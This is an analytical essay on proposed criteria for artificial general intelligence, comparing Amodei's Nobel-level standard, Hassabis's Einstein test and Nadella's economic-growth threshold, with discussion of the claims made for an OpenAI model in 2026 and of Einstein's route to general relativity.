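# Nobel-level performance, Einstein-like breakthroughs and economic impact as criteria for artificial general intelligence

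## What a threshold for artificial general intelligence is meant to mark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability, one that can reason, learn and solve problems across many subjects, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s without agreeing on how much ability it requires or whose ability should be the standard. Two people who agree about what a system can do may therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI. Several people who build and finance AI have proposed thresholds to settle the question. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a system that could have discovered relativity as Einstein did. Satya Nadella of Microsoft proposes an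 economy growing at 10% a year.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him giving his own view more firmly: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

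Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. His post, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*, also mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. Huang had an evident commercial interest in the news. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year, and he based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which is a strange thing to say about a threshold, because a measurement would show which of the three models had passed it.

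OpenAI was more guarded than its president. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the company's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal for AGI research, published its comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like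 environments that an AI must work out without instructions, Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to Business Standard, the higher score comes from a set-up that lets the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard set-up discards it. The score therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the system. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

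The same problem of boundaries arises with a proposed proof that OpenAI disclosed within days of the two claims. It addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A different and more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against adding up what several systems can do and crediting the total to one of them. It also finds that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". In September 2026 there were plenty of scores, but no agreed rule for deciding from them whether a system was AGI.

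People want such a rule because other things depend on what counts as AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the main ones: AGI is a goal in companies' mission statements, a prediction about when machines could take over much human labour, and, for some, the point at which extreme risks begin. Payments have depended on it too. Until an amendment in April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended certain payments once OpenAI reached AGI, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. There is no reason to expect one threshold to serve all these purposes, since a level of ability that should alarm a safety official may not matter financially.

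### How the term changed its meaning

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes the book's definition. That definition requires a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems unknown when it was built, but it does not mention a human level.

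That omission is consistent with the views of the group around Goertzel. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as outsiders who still wanted to build a thinking machine in the 1990s, when funding and interest had collapsed. They wanted to distinguish a general machine from the specialised programs of the day. They expected general machines to eventually surpass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

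OpenAI's 2018 charter shifted the emphasis to paid work and to outperforming people, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Musser reports that people have more recently come to conflate generality with superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and others use it to mean consciousness. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that time were already AGI, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things for which nobody had trained them.

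Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, thinks even current machines fall short because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. These experienced people are looking at much the same systems, but Agüera y Arcas is judging their range, Bach how efficiently they learn, and Goertzel their originality.

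### Breadth and depth

How many kinds of task a system can do (its breadth) doesn't determine how well it does them (its depth). A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human being but does nothing else. The first large language models could attempt almost any task in words, though they did most of them badly. Morris and colleagues built their 2023 framework on this distinction. They grade depth in six levels and divide each level into narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, and general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

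| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers hired online, task by task |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
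| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

The right-hand column records a judgement from September 2023, and the models in it are now several generations old. The grid is still useful for sorting definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's notion of AGI at level 1, Legg's at level 2 and the OpenAI charter's at level 4. Since these definitions fall at three of the six levels, a claim that AGI has arrived may be true at one level and false at another.

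The grid cannot give Astra a level, because it came with no benchmark and left open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass. The share was expected to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent even though they fail at many tasks. A system may also show jaggedness, meaning that it does very well at some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. A system can be quite jagged and still pass "most" tasks, but any failure would disqualify it if the requirement covered every task.

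### What one measures, and against whom

A criterion for AGI is what gets measured, and a threshold is how much of it counts as AGI. In Nadella's proposal, the criterion is economic growth and the threshold is 10% a year. People can accept one and reject the other. For example, an economist might agree with measuring growth but think 10% is the wrong figure.

Any comparison with humans also needs a reference class, the group of people with whom the system is compared. In 2023, Morris and colleagues chose adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's English prose only with that of literate and fluent people. Burnell and colleagues, writing at the same company less than three years later, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice can reverse the result, since a program that drafts contracts better than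 most school leavers may draft them worse than nearly every lawyer. Under the 2023 rule, the comparison group changes with each task, so a machine at level 2 must match the median translator at translating, the median programmer at programming, and so on through most cognitive tasks. Hardly any single person could meet this "human-level" standard.

Burnell and colleagues would score a machine separately on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, rather than give it a single total. They would set the machine and the human sample the same tasks, then report the percentage of people the machine outperforms in each faculty. A machine above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, but falling below the median in even one would probably mean it struggled with some real-world tasks. The design is sensible, but much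 of it can't be carried out without better tests, because the paper finds large gaps in the existing ones for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

Reference classes apply to a system's capability, which is what it can do when somebody tries it. Its effect is what its use has changed in the world. Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to rest on capability alone. If AGI were defined by how much human labour it had replaced, a law, a strike or an employer's caution could delay its arrival without changing the machine. This argument is sound as far as it concerns the machine, but a finance minister may reasonably care more about the effect.

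Forecasts for artificial general intelligence can vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the later date to the need for deployment as well as capability. That may not explain the whole 69-year gap, because the report also says that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

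### Necessary, sufficient, or only an indicator

A criterion for AGI can be necessary, sufficient or only an indicator, and arguments about AGI often go wrong by confusing these. A criterion is necessary if nothing can qualify without meeting it. Flour is necessary for a loaf of wheat bread, but a bag of flour is not a loaf. A criterion is sufficient if meeting it settles the matter. Having a twin is sufficient for not being an only child, but so is having an elder sister. An indicator only makes the conclusion more likely. A wet pavement suggests rain, but a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it.

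The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for AI, proposed five tasks for AGI, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues treat the tasks as close to necessary, since failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would be sufficient. Even the necessity of the kitchen task is doubtful, because it requires a robot body and most definitions of AGI do not. Marcus and Miles Brundage later listed ten tasks and described success at eight as strong evidence of generality. They therefore treat success as an indicator, as ARC Prize does when it cautions about its own test.

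A proxy is an indicator that people measure in place of what they want to know, and it is reliable only while the two are correlated. School exams, for example, track understanding well enough until teachers begin to drill pupils in the likely questions. Benchmarks have the same weakness when the answers are in a model's training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for test questions that developers have never seen.

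The three criteria differ on nearly all these points. Amodei and Hassabis both focus on what an AI system can do, though they compare it with very different humans (Nobel winners and Einstein), while Nadella focuses on its economic impact.

| Criterion | Who holds it | What it measures | Whom it compares with | When one could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level performance | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Capability across most fields | Nobel Prize winners | After trials in many fields, possibly before wide use |
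| Einstein-like breakthrough | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Capability to make a great discovery from earlier knowledge | Einstein, among the best who ever lived | For a past discovery, once examiners rule out later knowledge in the training data; for a new one, once scientists confirm it |
| Growth of 10% a year | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Effect on the whole economy | No person; the comparison is with ordinary growth rates | After the growth has happened and statisticians have measured it |

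## Nobel-level performance across fields

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. To specify when that period would begin, the essay lists six properties of powerful AI, only one of which mentions the Nobel Prize. Five months later, Anthropic (2025) used a shorter list when it advised the US government on a national plan for AI.

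| Property | Essay of October 2024 | Submission of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, maths, engineering and writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering |
| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), used with more skill than the most capable humans | The same interfaces, with no level of skill stated |
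| Long tasks | Works alone for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when necessary | The same |
| Physical world | Has no body, but controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
| Speed and number | The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Not listed |
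| Cooperation | The copies work separately or together, as people do | Not listed |

Amodei sums up his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic kept the phrase in its submission but left out his criteria for speed and number of copies, although a "country" implies many. This lowers the threshold, because a single slow system that matched laureates in most disciplines could qualify under the submission but not under Amodei's essay.

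Speed was the easiest requirement to meet. Amodei estimated that the systems of 2024 already read and wrote 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At those speeds, a 40-hour week of work takes between 24 minutes and four hours, unless the system has to wait for a laboratory or a reply. The number of copies depended on the size of computing clusters, which he expected to be large enough by about 2027.

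Amodei compares the intellect of powerful AI with that of Nobel Prize winners, but he sets a stricter standard for anything a person can do through a computer, where the comparison is with "the most capable humans in the world". That standard corresponds to the top level of the Google DeepMind grid, where a machine beats every human. Read literally, his definition excludes a system that outthinks laureates in biology but edits video slightly worse than the world's best editor. Amodei probably doesn't intend anything so strict, but he doesn't say how far short a system could fall and still qualify. He defines intelligence as general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and leaves open whether it is one thing or several. If it is several, there is no single answer to whether a system with uneven abilities is "smarter" than a laureate, because it might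 reason better and learn much worse.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still uses "powerful AI" in November 2026. Arena Magazine objects that hardly anyone outside the AI community associates AGI with science fiction, whereas millions of copies of something smarter than a Nobel laureate will sound like it to almost everybody. That is probably true, but the objection only concerns tone, and his list of six properties is still more precise than most definitions of AGI.

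Forecasts of when AI will meet the definition have been less precise. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the submission, the forecast is "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic then stated on its website that, according to the essay, such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is much firmer than what Amodei wrote.

### Benefits, dangers and the limits of intelligence

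Amodei chose this level because he thinks the benefits and dangers of AI become civilizational at that point. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. How much it adds depends on what else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to estimate the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning the gain from each additional unit of it.

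Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. Some experiments take a fixed time because cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might mainly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only a little. Laws, habits and institutions slow progress, as with clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics set absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to loosen many of the other constraints over time, for example by making it possible to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

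Amodei's main example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological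 progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about getting 100 years in one, because experiments and equipment would still need several rounds of trial and error.

Amodei calls this a guess, and it is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Scientists who succeed once tend to get more money, better students and better equipment, so repeated success is not clear evidence of skill. CRISPR is also a finding whose value somebody eventually noticed, so a proper estimate of the returns to intelligence would have to count the odd findings about bacteria that looked just as promising and led nowhere.

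He measures capability rather than effect because a country of geniuses could exist for years before its cures reached any patients.

The argument about danger depends even more on numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile and whether terrorists could use them. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment, and the pace of change could be destabilising. Amodei thinks the adviser would report perhaps the most serious threat in a century.

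Given Amodei's premises, that is hard to dispute. But a few hundred Nobel laureates are alive today, and no security adviser worries about them as a group. The danger comes from combining Nobel-level intellect with speed, numbers and the ability to act, so the case is weaker for the version that Anthropic sent to the government. Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

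### Three meanings of "Nobel-level"

One could call a system Nobel-level for any of three very different achievements: answering questions as well as a laureate, doing work that deserves a prize, or contributing to work that won one.

Contributing to a prize is the least demanding criterion. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* points out that the award was for the science behind the system, not for a discovery made by an AI. AlphaFold cannot write a novel or choose a research topic, and Amodei, who admires it greatly, still calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". If contributing to a prize were sufficient for AGI, AlphaFold would qualify, and so would many scientific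 instruments, such as microscopes. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus expects AI to help future laureates, as databases and calculators have done, but highly doubts that it will conceive and carry out Nobel-level work on its own in the next few years.

It would be fairly easy to test whether a system can answer questions as well as a laureate. Examiners could put the same questions to both, hide who wrote which answer, and ask specialists to choose the better one. But laureates did not win their prizes by answering questions, and many scientists without a prize know their fields just as well. A system may also give correct answers without understanding why they are correct. Scientific American describes an AI model that could predict how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the physical laws behind the orbit. The same article reports a study of 57 AI agents,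 which completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time but succeeded 1% of the time when they had to generate an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report. The article dates from October 2025, so neither figure is a good guide to current systems, but the gap shows how little one can infer about whole projects from success at individual tasks.

Amodei's criterion is closest to doing work that deserves a prize. His examples are all pieces of work: proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. He also insists that he means a "virtual biologist" who designs and runs experiments, not just a tool for analysing data. But some of his examples are easier than the comparison with laureates suggests. Mathematicians constantly prove previously unproved theorems, most of which are minor.

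To get credit for a discovery, an AI system would have to do the work itself. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that it would have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. Choosing the question can be a large part of a discovery, so a scientist who gives an AI a well-chosen problem may already have done much of what a Nobel Prize rewards.

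An AI could make a prize-worthy discovery entirely by itself without being general. For example, an automated laboratory might choose its own experiments and find a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but be unable to do anything except materials science.

Nobel laureates can be ignorant outside their own fields. Linus Pauling won the 1954 chemistry prize and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. A laureate in chemistry may also be a poor programmer and a dull writer, so a machine that programmed and wrote better than that laureate might still be ordinary at both. The definition is demanding only if the machine must beat the outstanding people in each field, just as the Google DeepMind grid changes the comparison group with each task.

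The generality in the intellectual part of Amodei's definition therefore comes entirely from the words "across most relevant fields", while the Nobel Prize indicates only the depth. Those words are also the vaguest in that part of the definition. Amodei gives five examples of relevant fields followed by "etc.", and does not say how many fields make "most". If those five were the whole list, a system that excelled at mathematics, programming and engineering but was poor at biology and writing would pass. If the list also included law, history and teaching, the same system might fail.

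### The Nobel Prize as a measuring instrument

The prize measures depth less directly than its prestige suggests. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that he looks for a discovery that is useful, has a rich impact and opens a door to further understanding. These are qualities of a result and depend partly on what other people do with it, so they are weaker evidence of the discoverer's intelligence. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, gives an example in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used an abnormally high concentration of chemicals and a thin film formed. Shirakawa was clever enough to see that the film mattered, but the discovery also depended on the intern's mistake.

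A Nobel Prize can come decades after the work it recognizes. Shirakawa and his colleagues published their work on conducting plastics in 1977 and won the prize in 2000. The gap was 18 years for the key work behind the mRNA vaccines (2005 to 2023), eight for CRISPR gene editing (2012 to 2020), and six for Shinya Yamanaka's method of reprogramming adult cells (2006 to 2012). AlphaFold was unusually quick, with three years between the main paper in 2021 and the award. These are famous cases, not a representative sample. But even three years is long for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months, so a Nobel-level system would probably be out of use before a Nobel committee recognized its work.

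Nobel Prizes also cannot identify Nobel-level performance in mathematics, programming or engineering, which have no Nobel Prize of their own, although Amodei names all three. Mathematicians have the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, but there is no Nobel category for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers) that Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge. In the sciences that do have prizes, there are more good discoveries than the committees can reward, so failing to win is hardly evidence that work is unimportant, though winning is reasonable evidence that it is important.

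The prize is even less informative about who did what. At most three people can share a science prize, and only two of the 2021 AlphaFold paper's 34 authors became laureates. An AI cannot currently win, because only living people, organizations and institutions are eligible. Suppose that one AI system finds a promising molecule, a second plans the experiments, and a chemist chooses the disease. The list of winners would not show how much either system had contributed, which someone judging whether either one is AGI would need to know.

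"Worthy of a Nobel Prize" can still serve as a rough description of quality if someone other than the Nobel committees applies it. Amodei names no judge, test or pass mark, while Kitano's challenge and the bet between Marcus and Brundage are more specific.

### A challenge and a bet

In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, Kitano (2016) challenged researchers to build an AI system that could make a Nobel-worthy discovery in biomedical science. His 2021 version, the Nobel Turing Challenge, is to build "AI Scientists" by 2050 that do research autonomously, produce a continuous flow of major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize. They would have to choose their topics strategically and explain their methods, their reasoning, and the value and social implications of their findings.

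The autonomy requirement excludes machines such as Adam, a robot scientist that studied enzymes in yeast. Adam formed hypotheses and tested them in a closed loop, but Kitano calls it highly automated rather than autonomous because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail.

He has described success in different ways. In AIwire (2020), he said that the Nobel committee would have to give an AI system the prize "without noticing it is an AI system". In the 2021 paper, he considers the challenge practically achieved when the committee "is alerted for any confusion on potential recipients", meaning that it can no longer assume a candidate is human. He mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met him. Both descriptions draw on Alan Turing's idea of testing a machine by whether judges can tell it from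 a person.

Requiring an AI to pass as human makes the challenge memorable but a worse measure. An AI that openly presented a cure for Alzheimer's disease would fail the 2020 test because it deceived nobody, while a convincing fake scientist could fool the committee with a discovery that humans had made. Kitano calls the prize a symbolic target and says the value lies in machines that keep making discoveries. A panel of scientists could assess that ability without requiring the machine to pose as a human.

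Kitano's preferred method also weakens the comparison with laureates. Human scientists try to pick hypotheses that will turn out to be important, whereas his machine would generate and test as many as possible, however unimportant they seem, because he expects some to lead to major discoveries. Critics might say that asking the right question matters more, but Kitano replies that AI researchers once thought brute force was hopeless for chess. He admits that science is harder, because the space of hypotheses may be infinite, published data contain errors, and experiments are slow and expensive. A system that succeeds by testing everything may lack the judgement people expect of a laureate, although patients will not care how it found their treatment. Its success would also be little evidence of ability in law or literature. Winning the challenge would therefore be enough to show Nobel-level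 performance in science, but only an indicator of AGI.

The bet is much broader. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, none of which involves physical action. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, is much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

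By their count, ordinary adults might be expected to manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Two need expert ability, in law and in programming. The remaining four would stretch the most proficient humans: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". For the books, screenplays and discoveries, they allow little or no human involvement.

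Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges together. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and can take months to decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task would be allowed, since people also need to study screenplays before they write a good one. The cost must be modest, which Marcus and Brundage put at around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. These conditions address how much help and money a system may have before its success stops being its own, which Amodei's definition leaves open.

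Because eight tasks are enough, a system could fail at Nobel-level science altogether and still win the bet for Brundage. It could miss any two of the four hardest tasks if it did everything else. Success at science alone would supply only one of the eight passes needed. Like Amodei's "most relevant fields", the bet gives most of the weight to breadth, but it specifies the fields and how many a system may fail.

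It is less exact about the discoveries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematical task, Marcus and Brundage specified 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and required success on all 20. They set no comparable test for scientific discoveries. If an AI announces a discovery in the autumn of 2027, the judges may have only a few months to decide whether it is "paradigm-shifting". The Nobel committee had 23 years to assess the importance of conducting plastics.

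## Breakthroughs like Einstein's

It can take years to find out whether a new discovery matters. Demis Hassabis avoids the wait by using a discovery that physicists accepted long ago, Einstein's theory of gravity. His proposal, the Einstein test, is to give an AI system only what people knew before the theory existed and see whether it arrives at the theory.

### From Go to general relativity

In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis said that AI systems could play the board game Go at world champion level and asked, "But could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using the information Einstein had. He wanted systems to "invent their own hypotheses or conjectures about science, not just prove existing ones". He repeated the point at Davos, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, saying that solving an equation or a conjecture was not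 enough and that humanity needed groundbreaking conjectures like those a new Einstein might make.

Hassabis gave his most exact version of the test on 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science. In the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he proposes training a system on nothing written after 1911 and seeing "if it could come up with general relativity like Einstein did" in 1915 (the transcript misprints the year as 1950). He called this a true test of "a full AGI system" and thought that success was still a few years away. In June he told Albergotti, in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (2026), that true creativity means forming a new concept instead of extrapolating from what humans already know.

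Rediscovering relativity is a better test than inventing a game like Go, because a new game has no correct answer and players might need decades to judge its quality. "Relativity" could mean special relativity (1905), which describes space and time for observers moving at constant speed, or general relativity (1915), which adds acceleration and gravity. Hassabis means general relativity, since his 1911 cutoff falls after special relativity was published. That cutoff also lets the system read Einstein's early work on general relativity, so the difficulty of the test depends on the date chosen.

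Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". Some people think this describes superintelligence, because hardly any human could have found general relativity. He answers that AGI should be able to do everything people can do with the human brain's architecture. Einstein had that architecture, so Hassabis is comparing AGI with everyone who has ever lived, including the most exceptional people.

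### Solving a problem and choosing one

Someone who proves a conjecture starts with a statement that another person thought worth proving, but someone who invents one has to choose from an unlimited number of statements, most of them false or trivial. There is no rule for predicting which will matter. Similarly, the rules of Go define what counts as winning, so a program can learn which moves lead to a win, but they don't define what makes a game worth playing for centuries.

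In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) write that new ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is judging which are worth pursuing. Older programs, such as Graffiti in graph theory and the Ramanujan Machine in number theory, already generate conjectures automatically, which is easy if their quality doesn't matter. Hassabis calls this judgement taste and thinks it is probably the hardest thing in science. Proofs can require originality too, since mathematicians have sometimes had to create new concepts to settle an old conjecture. But Hassabis wants to see a system choose the problem itself, by deciding which question to ask or which assumption to drop.

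The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into three kinds, which he illustrated with a bag of beans.

| Kind of reasoning | Peirce's beans | An example from astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from the bag, so they are white. | Calculating a planet's orbit from a known law of gravity |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white. So all the beans in the bag are white. | Finding Kepler's laws in observations of the planets |
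| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white, so they are probably from the bag. | Explaining an odd orbit by an unseen planet |

Deduction is used to solve a stated problem, induction to find a pattern in data, and abduction to guess at a cause. Abduction in this sense can leave the existing theory unchanged. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also departed from predictions, astronomers again kept Newton's law and proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan.

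Einstein replaced an existing law, so Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) extends abduction to cover inventing a new rule. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy distinguishes ordinary abduction, such as a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease, from "manipulative abduction", in which someone invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that language models can do the ordinary kind. A breakthrough like Einstein's can therefore be defined as replacing an assumption on which the rest of a field relies with one that leads to new, testable predictions.

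### How Einstein found his assumptions

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, bases his history on the work of philosopher of science John Norton. Mass has two roles in Newton's physics. Inertial mass (mᵢ) is how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass (m_g) is how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore obeys mᵢa = m_g g, where a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel out and every body falls with the same acceleration, g. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

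In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He later called this his happiest thought. If the person lets go of a bunch of keys, the keys stay beside them because both fall at the same rate. Conversely, objects dropped in a closed box accelerating through deep space hit the floor just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, which physicists call the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had proposed that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

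He then realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. They came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent the next two years on a worse theory. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't account for rotation.

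That November he sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. On the 18th, he announced that his revised theory gave the correct orbit for Mercury, and on the 25th he presented the final equations. Zahavy writes them as

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left-hand side describes the curvature of space and time, the right-hand side describes the matter and energy in them, and κ is a constant.

### Whether a language model could do the same

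Zahavy's argument that current language models could not have done this has four premises:

1. A theory rests on axioms, its basic assumptions, and nobody can deduce these from the theory itself.
2. A system that learns from data does so by correcting its errors, and Newton's theory of gravity made almost none.
3. Einstein therefore found his axioms in another way, by imagining a physical experience.
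4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.

He concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump from experience to axioms. But he accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, and even find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein by two years.

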